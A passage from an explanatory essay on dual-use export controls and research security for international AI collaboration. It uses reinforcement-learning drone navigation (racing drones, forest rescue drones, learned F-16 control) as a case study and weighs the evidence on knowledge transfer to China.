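# Dual-Use Controls on AI Research Subfields in International Collaboration

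## What dual use means and how joint research passes knowledge across borders

Dual-use controls on AI research are rules about what researchers may share with partners abroad when their work could serve a military or otherwise harmful purpose as well as a civilian one. Governments write some of these rules into export law, and research funders and universities attach others to grants and partnerships. Most of the rules predate modern AI. States designed them for weapons, materials and machine parts, and now have to decide whether to apply them to certain subfields of AI. A subfield is a branch of research named for its method or problem, such as reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error from rewards) or computer vision (software that interprets images). Reinforcement learning for self-driving vehicles and drones is a good test case, because the algorithm that teaches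 a delivery robot to cross a street can also teach a weapon to move over open ground.

### Two senses of dual use

Export-control officers and biologists use the term "dual use" differently. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export-control specialists still use the term in much the same way, for technologies with both civilian and military uses. EU law does the same, according to EUR-Lex's summary *Dual use export controls*, and covers any item with both civil and military uses, including software and technical information.

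People who study the effects of technology on society apply the term more broadly, to anything with a good intended use and a harmful use that its developers did not intend. The term can be broad in biology too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* cites a US regulation on pathogen research that defines work as dual use if it might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security.

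The same software can be dual-use in one sense but not the other. Betaflight is free flight-control software for small multi-rotor drones. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, report that Ukrainian drone makers now use it widely to build kamikaze drones. An export-control officer would call it dual-use because it is civilian software with a military use. The other sense depends on whether that use is harmful, and many people would say that a country defending itself against invasion is doing nothing wrong. Righetti and Boulanin also warn that military use is not necessarily misuse.

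AI can also be misused outside the military. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Boulanin and colleagues treat it as a clear case of misuse, though it involved no army or weapon. A university office that screened only for military applications would stop the drone project but approve the voice-cloning one.

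Research is dual use if it has civilian uses and also military or otherwise harmful ones. Export licensing is based mainly on the narrower sense, which covers only civilian and military uses.

### Why AI is harder to fence off than enrichment

A general-purpose technology is one whose basic methods have a very wide range of applications. AI qualifies because a learning algorithm is not tied to any particular subject. An engineer supplies examples or a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to match the examples or increase the reward. The same code can train a model to detect parcels or armoured vehicles, depending on which photographs the engineer supplies.

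Citation records give some idea of how far AI methods spread. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They scored each subfield by Shannon entropy, which rises as its influence spreads more evenly over more disciplines. Machine learning and computer vision averaged about 2.0, against about 1.4 for web search and information retrieval, and machine-learning results were used in fields as distant as biomedical and environmental engineering. AI subfields also borrow from one another. The rate at which computer-vision papers cited machine-learning papers rose from 0.8 to 1.3 times that expected by chance, and the rate for language-processing papers rose from 0.6 to 1.1 times.

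Uranium enrichment is also dual use, but it is much easier to control than AI research. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and both power stations and bombs need enriched uranium. But the knowledge is of little use without uranium and a specialised plant, and inspectors can count both. Nuclear materials, facilities and equipment have their own category on the EU control list. Few people outside the nuclear industry have reason to want the technology, so controlling it restricts little harmless work.

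Righetti and Boulanin draw a similar contrast between nuclear weapons and mobile weapons made from open designs and off-the-shelf parts. Regulators decide who may do certain nuclear research, where they may do it, and whether they may publish it, and only a few well-resourced actors could build a nuclear weapon anyway. Any motivated group could build the mobile weapon.

Computing hardware is the one physical ingredient of AI that officials can trace. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts it with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and send effortlessly. But hardware matters most for the largest models, and a university group can train a small drone controller without a data centre. When the Centre wrote its brief in 2024, governments had not agreed on whether to call AI models "dual-use". A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used the term for the most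 capable general models, while the EU's AI Act did not apply it to AI models.

### What a joint project passes on

Two laboratories that work together exchange several kinds of thing, and these differ a great deal in how public they are. From most to least public:

- Published papers. Li and colleagues describe it as standard practice, since about 2012, for authors at the top AI conferences to post a preprint while reviewers are still reading the paper. Anyone in the world can see the result within a day. A paper still leaves its reader with work to do, and Righetti and Boulanin rate a theoretical paper as less "misuse ready" than a mature software package.
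- Code. Authors usually release it alongside the preprint. Having the code is not the same as being able to run it: without testing and documentation, Righetti and Boulanin note, even experts may struggle to reuse it. A partner in a joint project gets the code together with the person who wrote it.
- Data sets. Public benchmarks are open to everyone. Driving logs, flight recordings and other data that cost money to collect often stay with whoever collected them, and a partner sees them only by agreement.
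- Trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, which SIPRI describes as essentially the model's "knowledge". In reinforcement learning the equivalent is the trained policy, the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A model takes less engineering to put to use than a paper does. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, which both the US and the Chinese military reportedly use. Other models stay on the developer's own servers.
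- Unpublished results. These include drafts, intermediate measurements and failed experiments. A partner would eventually read the successes in print, but failures seldom reach print, and knowing what not to try saves months.
- Tacit skill. This is the know-how that people pick up by working side by side and could not fully write down, such as how to set a reward so that a robot does not learn a shortcut, or how to tell a bug from a bad idea.

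A competent partner would therefore get the papers, released code, public data and open models without any collaboration. Export officials use the term "foreign availability" for whether the restricted party can obtain the same knowledge elsewhere. The joint project adds private data, unreleased models, an early look at results, and skill.

Even without an agreement between institutions, know-how crosses borders through study and hiring. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, followed the careers of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that 57% had earned their first degree in China. Of those, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022, and the rest work abroad, many in American laboratories.

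Knowledge also moves from East to West. Bloomberg's *China Closing In on US as Leader in Global Science, Study Shows* (2025) reports an analysis of almost six million papers across all the sciences, which found that scientists based in China held 45% of the leadership roles in joint US–China studies in 2023, up from 30% in 2010. If joint work were restricted, the American side would lose access to some knowledge too.

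### Export control, intangible transfer and deemed export

Export control laws require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. In the EU, the applicant must tell the authorities who will receive the item, in which country and for what purpose, and then keep records for five years. The law treats researchers as exporters and sending a file electronically as an export.

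The EU list has ten categories, including electronics, computers, sensors and lasers, and navigation and avionics, but none for artificial intelligence. SIPRI explains that AI can be covered indirectly, because algorithms, training data and models may count as the "software" or "technology" that belongs to a listed item. "Technology" here means the information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item (King's College London, 2020), so a design document can need a licence just as the device does.

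Intangible transfer means passing on controlled software or knowledge by email, download, conversation or teaching instead of by shipping goods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation divides it into technical data, such as blueprints and formulae, and technical assistance. It happens often in universities. The University of Cambridge tells its staff that an export can be an upload to an overseas server, a trip abroad with controlled files on a laptop, or a phone call. A call counts if the speaker reads out a controlled document or describes it in enough detail to convey much the same information. UK government guidance, *Export of technology remote access and the use of cloud computing services*, applies the same test to video calls and also requires a licence for controlled material in slides on a shared screen. The licence requirement applies even if the material is encrypted.

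Knowledge can cross a border in conversation, where customs officers have no shipment to inspect. SIPRI lists detecting illicit transfers among the particular problems states face in controlling such exchanges.

American law also covers exchanges inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), part of the US Commerce Department's regulations, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a professor in California who shows controlled source code to a visiting foreign student has exported it. The definition covers source code, which programmers read and edit, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance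 from a US national laboratory, counts reading a specification, discussing it and hands-on training as releases.

The rule matters in AI because so many people in American laboratories come from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies of top papers in which researchers originally from China contributed at least as much to American AI output as researchers from the United States did. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. British law has no routine equivalent, and the University of Cambridge advises that export controls cover transfers within the UK only in exceptional circumstances.

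Much academic AI research is exempt from all of these requirements because export controls generally don't cover research meant for open publication, which American law calls the fundamental research exemption. However, WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, quotes British guidance that authors still need a licence to send controlled research overseas for peer review, because it does not enter the public domain until publication.

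### Research security

Research security is the wider set of measures by which governments, funders and universities try to keep research from being misused or taken by foreign states. Export controls apply to an item and its destination, while research security concerns who the partner is, who pays them, and what the researcher has disclosed, so a project can pass one and fail the other. A theory paper written with a university close to a foreign military may need no export licence but still lose its grant. Controlled sensor code sent to a trusted ally may raise no concerns among funders but still need a licence.

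These measures show most clearly in research funding. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the UK's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. Australian Research Council funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Those sums cover all fields, and funders can make such cuts without any change to the export list. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, set up to pursue economic espionage, also relied largely on disclosure rules. In its early years, it mostly prosecuted academics for leaving Chinese ties off their federal grant applications.

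### How much AI research crosses borders

In the most recent count, the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University surveyed 118,000 AI papers from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that about 60% of the papers involved more than one institution and that international collaboration accounted for 29.9%. Caixin does not say whether the second figure is a share of all the papers or only of those involving more than one institution. If it is the latter, about 18% of all the papers were international. The first reading fits better with figures for the top conferences, where Li and colleagues put the international share for 2020–2024 at 40% in computer vision and 31% in language processing.

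China's share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the EU fell from over 57% to less than 25%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The research-data company Digital Science found that China was the leading AI collaborator of the United States, the UK and the EU, according to Ellis (2025) in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. At the top conferences, US–China work made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration in 2020–2024, a larger share than that of any other pair of countries.

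That partnership is nonetheless shrinking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and date the height of international collaboration to 2017–2021. They call the years since 2022 a "strategic bifurcation". Zhang told The Wire China that work between the two countries peaked in 2019, so the decline predates the March 2026 dispute over whether NeurIPS would accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Strategist reports the same peak across 74 critical technologies, including AI. In those fields, American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of The Strategist's analysis. China can remain America's main partner despite this decline because it now publishes so much.

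Machine learning, the subfield closest to the drone and vehicle example, looks like the extreme case. Li and colleagues found that only 5% of co-author pairs there crossed a border in 2020–2024, and they suspect worsening US–China relations are the reason. That explanation is uncertain, because machine learning co-authorship with industry also dropped steeply in their data, to 11%, and diplomacy does not obviously explain that.

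## Reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles and drones as a test case

Suppose two universities in different countries train small drones to fly through forests to help rescue teams search for missing people. Satellite positioning is unreliable there, so each drone has to find its way with a camera and motion sensors. The rescuers choose the search area and examine the pictures, while the learned software only flies the drone. An army might want the same software, because soldiers also operate in forests and an enemy can jam satellite signals.

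### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains software using a score, whereas many other machine-learning systems learn from examples that come with the right answers. The software tries something, receives a number for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. This suits flying because nobody can write down the right motor command for every moment of a flight, but it is easy to tell whether the drone hit a tree.

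Four terms describe the set-up:

- The state is the situation at one moment, including the drone's position, speed and tilt and the location of the trees. Sensors capture only part of it, and that part is the observation.
- An action is a command the software can give at that moment, such as more thrust or a turn to the left.
- The reward is the number that follows each action. The forest drone might gain points for getting closer to its goal and lose them for touching a branch.
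- The policy, usually a neural network, turns each observation into an action.

Training aims for the largest total reward over time, not the largest reward at each step. Researchers call this total the return, and they usually give later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Gusts and sensor errors make every flight different, so the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest average, or expected, discounted return, J(π) = E[G]. A drone with a good policy slows down before a thicket, because losing a little progress lowers the expected return less than a likely crash would.

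Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way to find such a policy, trains two networks together. The policy network picks actions, and the critic network estimates the expected return from each situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. Each update changes the policy only slightly, so a few lucky flights cannot distort it much. Only the policy network goes on the drone, because the critic is needed only for training.

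*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel trained with PPO. Swift's policy takes in 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve locate the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the previous action. It outputs four numbers, one for total thrust and three for the rates of rotation. The reward has terms for progress towards the gate, for keeping the gate in the camera's view and for smooth commands, and a penalty for crashing.

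A half-trained policy crashes constantly, so researchers train in simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift on 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. But simulated air, motors and cameras never quite match real ones, so a policy that flies perfectly in simulation may fail on a real drone. The team therefore recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the recording to correct the simulator, and trained the policy further. In simulated tests with realistic noise or aerodynamics, three competing methods could not finish a single lap. The team concedes that this comparison was not entirely fair, since those methods had no real flight data. The methods did better when given some, but only Swift finished reliably.

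Another remedy is domain randomisation. Researchers randomly vary properties such as drag and motor strength during training, so that the real drone is one more variation. This method was among those that failed in the Swift tests, but a later team won races with it.

### The forest-drone project

Several groups have done research similar to the rescue example. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), a policy trained in simulation flew 589 metres over 20 real flights without a collision. It reached 3.8 metres per second under tree canopy. In simulation, it succeeded 86% of the time and struggled when it had to back out of dead ends.

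The drone in *AirGym* (2025) flew just over 20 metres through a small wood at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its developers kept it about half a metre above the ground so that its camera would not see the tree canopy, which the simulator did not reproduce. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy designed for places with neither satellite positioning nor a radio link. The policy gives velocity commands that an off-the-shelf commercial drone can follow.

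A drone can use separate software for flying and for choosing where to fly. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *Aerial Inspection Behaviors via RL-based Quadrotor Control for Under-canopy Forest Environments*, trained a policy that sets the speed of each motor and keeps the drone pointed at whatever it is inspecting. The learned policy contains no information about the mission, because conventional planning software works out the best order in which to visit the places a user has marked on a map.

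The two universities would share the learning algorithm, the simulator, the reward function, the flight data, the trained policy and their know-how. How much each would help a military project depends on how much civilian and military flight use the same methods. Most of the public evidence on this overlap comes from drone racing and fighter aircraft.

### Drone racing

In first-person-view racing, pilots steer small drones through gates while wearing goggles that show the drone's camera feed. Until recently, human pilots were far faster than any software. The two best autonomous teams in a 2019 competition took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

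Swift closed that gap, winning 15 of 25 head-to-head races against three human champions and setting the fastest time by half a second. The humans had a week to practise on the track. Eight of Swift's ten defeats came from collisions and two from being slower. But the team had collected its correction data with external motion-capture cameras on that same indoor track, which nobody could do in an unfamiliar wood.

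An April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi removed that advantage. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed one forward camera and a set of motion sensors, and banned external positioning even for fine-tuning. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace* how their team from Delft University of Technology won both the main time trial and a knockout tournament against human and AI competitors. The team's drone reached 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h) and beat three human world champions in turn, although the organisers' results list no finishing time for either drone in the final. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international race.

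The Delft policy is a small neural network, with three layers of 64 neurons, that runs 500 times a second on the drone's own flight controller. The team trained it with PPO and heavy domain randomisation. It once completed the course with half its camera images corrupted. Faster versions were less reliable. The fastest finished in under 17 seconds, while the most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of its 43 flights.

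Humans won the next edition, in January 2026. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers, reports that the world champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four. The drone hit a gate in the deciding race. Dajani (2026), writing for the institute in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, says few people in the hall had expected a human to win. *On Your Own* (2025) describes another drone that beat professional pilots in a hall fitted with instruments and was competitive with a champion without those instruments.

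Defence companies have been interested in drone racing for years. Lockheed Martin helped run the 2019 series, in which a Delft team also won the million-dollar prize. The American defence company Anduril set up its own race, the AI Grand Prix, with a final scheduled for November 2026 in Ohio. According to the Drone Champions League, its partner in the event, teams qualify by submitting flight software to a virtual race. *Anduril postavio izazov*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reports a prize fund of $500,000 and the chance of a job at Anduril. Russians may not enter, and Chinese winners are not guaranteed a job. The defence start-up Neros builds the drones.

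Universities also use the same facilities for civilian and military work. Purdue University's *Purdue twins win racing competition for fixed-wing drones* describes an indoor hall, equipped to track aircraft to the millimetre, where commercial and defence partners check the control software of civilian and military drones.

This suggests that defence companies value people who can train racing policies, but it is not evidence that anyone has put such a policy into a weapon. Bahnam and colleagues write that such fast flight immediately suggests military uses, both offensive and defensive, though they hope the main applications will be civilian.

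### Learned control of fighter aircraft

The US military has tested learned control much more directly. Its research agency, DARPA, runs the Air Combat Evolution programme, which began with simulated dogfights between F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that switched between several policies, each trained for a different part of a fight. The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second in the tournament.

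The programme then moved to real flights in VISTA, an F-16 that an AI agent can fly. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) is an Air Force test pilot's account of the work this required. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined in 2022 and had its neural network flying the aircraft within six months, which can take other teams years. MIT's computer science laboratory had also trained a network of the same type to navigate a field from camera images.

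VISTA's agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would. They did not have to find their opponent, because the opposing aircraft sent them its own data (possibly fewer than 100 numbers), which a real enemy would not do. Even with this help, the programme cost tens of millions of dollars and needed hundreds of specialists, so it is poor evidence that a university partner could pass on a comparable capability.

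Search contributes a free training environment, written in fewer than 300 lines of code, that puts the flight equations of an F-16 into Gymnasium, a standard Python package for reinforcement-learning experiments. In one study, the agent trained with PPO, the algorithm used for both Swift and the Delft drone, to fly down a virtual tunnel without touching the walls. But Search warns that findings from small-drone simulators would probably not hold for fighters, even with the same observations, actions and rewards, because fighters fly and manoeuvre very differently.

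### What would carry over from the forest drone

The learning algorithm, PPO, would carry over to military use almost unchanged. It is not specific to forests or even to flying, and researchers have used it to train controllers for racing drones and a simulated F-16. It is also public, so a foreign military laboratory would not need a university partnership to get it.

Part of the simulator would carry over too. Its model of a small four-rotor drone would suit any similar drone, whatever the purpose, but would be of little use for a fighter jet. The simulated trees are specific to woodland flight, but that flight need not be for rescue. AirGym's developers used one platform for flying through forest, following a path at speed and flying at an imaginary balloon.

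The reward function is the part most specific to the civilian task. The two universities might reward slow, even coverage of the ground, so that rescuers get clear pictures. Other terms, such as those for making progress and avoiding crashes, apply to almost any flying robot. Rewards are also easy to rewrite. Bahnam and colleagues say that slight changes would turn their racing method into one for smooth, longer flights. A harmless reward function therefore gives little assurance that someone else won't use the rest of the code for harm.

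How useful flight data is to others depends on what the drone recorded. Measurements of how it responds to commands are useful for the same model and much less so for another. Swift's corrections, for example, depended on its airframe, sensors and track. Images of branches and undergrowth would help anyone flying through similar woodland. Neither kind of data would teach a system to recognise a military target. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect the quality and scope of military data sets to be the main limit on how well autonomous weapons work and how far they spread.

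The trained policy is the closest to a finished product. It would steer a similar drone around trees in a similar forest, whether the user was a soldier or a rescuer. If it produced velocity commands, as the policy by Dutta and colleagues does, the recipient might not even need the original model of drone. How export law would classify the policy file is less obvious.

However, a policy can fail when conditions change. The Delft drone's vision relies on rectangular gates, and Swift's vision can fail if the track looks different from the one in training. But the policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* went from simple simulated obstacles to real trees with no further training, so a forest policy might adapt to new surroundings better than a racing one. It would still only fly the drone, since choosing a target is a different task that the rescue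 policy was not trained for.

Know-how would transfer most widely and is the hardest part to get elsewhere. All the teams in the 2025 Abu Dhabi race had the same drones and could read the same papers. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the work of one team that finished on the podium in several events but reached only 43 km/h in the main time trial, less than half the Delft drone's top speed on that track. Because the hardware was identical, most of that difference must come from the software and the skill of the people who wrote it.

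Researchers later publish some of this skill. The Delft team explains that its drone crashed during violent manoeuvres because a motion sensor had reached its limit. The version that won the time trial crashed in two of four flights before the team found a correction, and in none of the three flights afterwards. Those are very few flights, but anyone can now read about the problem and the solution.

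### How researchers see the risk

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call many of the algorithms behind civilian robots inherently dual-use. Their example of a ground system is a tracked military vehicle that can move, detect troops and fire. They say the methods it needs already exist as extensions of research on self-driving cars and computer vision. Combining these methods takes real work, but engineers who can do it are not scarce.

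The computers are also widely available. The 2024 paper reports that Russia's Lancet attack drone carries an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small commercial computer. Swift ran its gate detector on the same model. The paper also matches the specifications of Shield AI's V-Bat, an American military drone, to the newer Jetson Orin NX, which the Delft team used. That module was about 48 times less powerful than the chips covered by the 2023 US export limits, so those limits hardly affect drones like these.

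The 2024 paper therefore concludes that governments should secure military data sets and trained weapon models but leave basic AI research alone. It argues that the knowledge has already spread too widely to take back and that restrictions on researchers can backfire. For example, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen early in the Cold War, and he went on to lead China's rocket programme.

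The argument about data is more convincing for recognising targets than for flying. An army needs pictures of enemy vehicles to identify them, and civilian researchers have little reason to collect those. But it could use civilian data for flying between trees, and Swift needed less than a minute of real flight to correct its simulator. The paper's advice would therefore protect the data needed for targeting but do little about the navigation skills in the forest project.

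*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes the gap between civilian and military AI as unusually small and warns that this tempts governments to overregulate research. It also describes a limit on how easily trained systems can move between uses. In its example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may not notice until it is in combat.

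The 2025 paper proposes regulating the finished weapon, with extra oversight for military systems that meet two criteria. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings. Machine learning must also contribute to targeting or to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a human supervises. The rescue drone depends on machine learning but plays no part in targeting. It would fall outside the rule even if a similar learned flight policy later flew a weapon to its destination, unless that weapon also used machine learning for the attack itself.

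Righetti and Boulanin worry more about what roboticists release. Besides Betaflight, the software that ran on Swift and is also used in Ukrainian attack drones, they point to ROS, an open-source set of tools for building robots. ROS began as a civilian project and now has a military version, ROS-M. The Islamic State has also used commercial drones and open-source ground-control software in attacks.

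They suggest that researchers judge each project by how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. In their sample grid, likelihood and severity are each scored from 1 to 3, then multiplied to give the risk. A project with a medium likelihood of misuse and severe consequences scores 6, which counts as high. The forest drone would probably score well above a surgical robot. Righetti and Boulanin say it is easy to foresee someone using open software for vision-based navigation in drone surveillance and strikes. They expect the risk to grow as general models start to work on many types of robot, because misuse would take less engineering. But they think closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging, and would prefer that roboticists write their own guidance, including safeguards for the riskiest releases.

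In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) discuss the difficulty of verifying compliance with arms control. They give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a Cold War treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. There is no comparable test for neural networks, because methods for interpreting their internal workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz focus mainly on language models in military planning and command, but the difficulty also applies to drones. If the foreign partner reused the forest policy in a military drone, an inspector could not establish the policy's purpose from the network's weights alone.

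## The argument for safeguards on shared AI research

A safeguard is any condition on a collaboration short of a ban, such as a review before work starts, limited access to data, or an agreement to withhold a trained model. The argument for safeguards on shared AI research has four premises:

1. Some AI research has military or intelligence value.
2. A foreign partner gains something from collaborating that it would not get from the published paper.
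3. A safeguard would deny or delay that gain.
4. Preventing the gain is worth more than the research lost.

The argument requires all four premises, which can hold for one part of a project and fail for another. In the forest-drone project, premise 2 fails for the learning algorithm because the algorithm is public, but the unpublished flight data might satisfy all four.

### Military and intelligence value

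Premise 1 is the easiest to support. The US Air Force has flown an F-16 controlled by a neural network, and a defence company uses drone racing to recruit. Intelligence agencies have other uses for AI, such as hiding messages or breaking into networks, and software that steers a drone between trees would help them less than it would help soldiers. A reviewer therefore has to ask who might misuse the work as well as how.

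Critics can reply that premise 1 covers too much, since armies also rely on weather forecasts, batteries and statistics, and few people would want officials to review every joint project in those fields. But the premise claims only that some AI research has such value, in varying degrees. A trained policy that flies a drone through woodland is much closer to a weapon than the general algorithm that trained it. Defenders of safeguards can therefore keep premise 1, but they need the other premises to decide which projects to review.

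### What partners gain beyond the paper

A joint AI project gives a partner unpublished material and practical skill, which can matter a great deal, as the 2025 Abu Dhabi drone race suggests. Published algorithms are different. AI researchers publish so much, and so early, that a patient partner needs little collaboration to get them, which is a good reason not to restrict them.

The Chinese government has openly treated collaboration as a way to learn. According to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, the government wanted cooperation to speed up modernisation, narrow technological gaps and teach Chinese organisations how the strongest research systems work. China's five-year plan for 2016–20 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, and the next two plans did not, though the institute does not conclude that cooperation has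 become unimportant. Many countries send researchers abroad for similar reasons, so these aims are not evidence of misuse.

More direct evidence of a harmful gain comes from MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, which publicly warned about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reports that MI5 described the institute as having "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to fund academic research that improves the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 academics linked to the UK had contributed to its projects, whose topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

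*‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that MI5 had never before published such an alert independently, and that China rejected the accusation. MI5 accepted that many academics had acted in good faith. Infosecurity Magazine's *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* quotes MI5's warning that some may not have known CGTRI was funding the Chinese project they worked on. MI5 advised universities to trace the funding of any collaboration with a Chinese institution.

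Academics who continue such work now face a legal risk. The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service, if the person knows this or ought reasonably to know it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the warning puts universities and academics "on notice".

The warning is limited evidence because outsiders cannot tell from a count of people and a list of topics how many of the academics worked on AI, what the ministry learned from them, or whether it could have read the same results in a journal. MI5 may know, but intelligence agencies rarely publish their evidence. Still, funding is better evidence of a gain than co-authorship alone. A funder can choose the questions, and some of the work would not exist without its money, so it may benefit even if the researchers publish everything.

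In a 2022 speech, the head of MI5 said that China gathers privileged information through many channels, an approach sometimes called the "thousand grains of sand" strategy. If he is right, reviewers who consider one project at a time may underestimate the total harm, since each project reveals only a little. But the idea is hard to test, because any innocent exchange could look like part of the strategy.

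### The House committee reports

The American evidence comes largely from publication records. In September 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the House education committee published *CCP on the Quad*, a report on research links between the United States and China. ABC News' *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says* reports that investigators identified about 8,800 publications in which researchers funded by the US Defense Department or intelligence agencies had worked with Chinese researchers.

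More than 2,000 Pentagon-funded papers had co-authors directly affiliated with China's "defense research and industrial base", according to *'Lack of Legal Guardrails'*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. The topics included hypersonics, nuclear physics, and AI and autonomy.

A second report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, followed in September 2025. It covers about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had Chinese collaborators. The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* reports that some 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion supported these papers. The committee's press release, *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships*, says that about 800 of the papers involved direct collaboration with "Chinese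 military entities".

The $2.5 billion is the total value of the grants, which averaged about $3.6 million each. Grants that large would usually pay for more than two papers each, so the joint work probably cost much less. The committee's wording also varies. In a statement on *Containment Breach*, a later investigation of Energy Department research, the House Select Committee on the CCP calls the same partners "Chinese defense entities", which could include organisations outside the armed forces. The counts also cover many sciences, so they don't show how much of the work was AI.

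*Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), a report by the majority staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that China exploits partnerships between American and Chinese universities to strengthen its military and its means of repression. A joint institute is a more plausible way to transfer practical skill than a single paper, because its staff and students can work together for years. Several American universities have ended joint programmes with Chinese universities in recent years, amid pressure from Republicans.

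### What a co-authored paper proves

A co-authored paper is good evidence that the named people contributed to the same result, and it usually identifies their employers and funders. But it does not show who learned from whom. Scientists based in China lead many joint US–China studies, so the American side probably learned a good deal too. A paper also does not show what a partner gained beyond its published contents, which everyone can read. Even a co-author at a defence laboratory may have used none of the work in a weapon.

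Counting papers can also miss harmful transfers, because a visitor who copies a data set or learns a laboratory's methods may never become a co-author. The House figures could therefore overstate or understate the problem.

Repeated collaboration is more suggestive. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes letters that two congressional chairmen sent about a Stanford professor. The chairmen wrote that about 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and that 31 of those were with a Chinese research centre under US export restrictions. That many joint papers make some exchange of skill likely, but they do not show that the centre received anything harmful.

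Stronger evidence would connect a specific collaboration to a later military use. Investigators might find that a military system contains unpublished code from a joint project, or show that a partner's military work sped up after the collaboration while similar laboratories' work did not. Without such evidence, premise 2 is well supported as a claim about learning but much less so as a claim about harm.

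### Foreign availability

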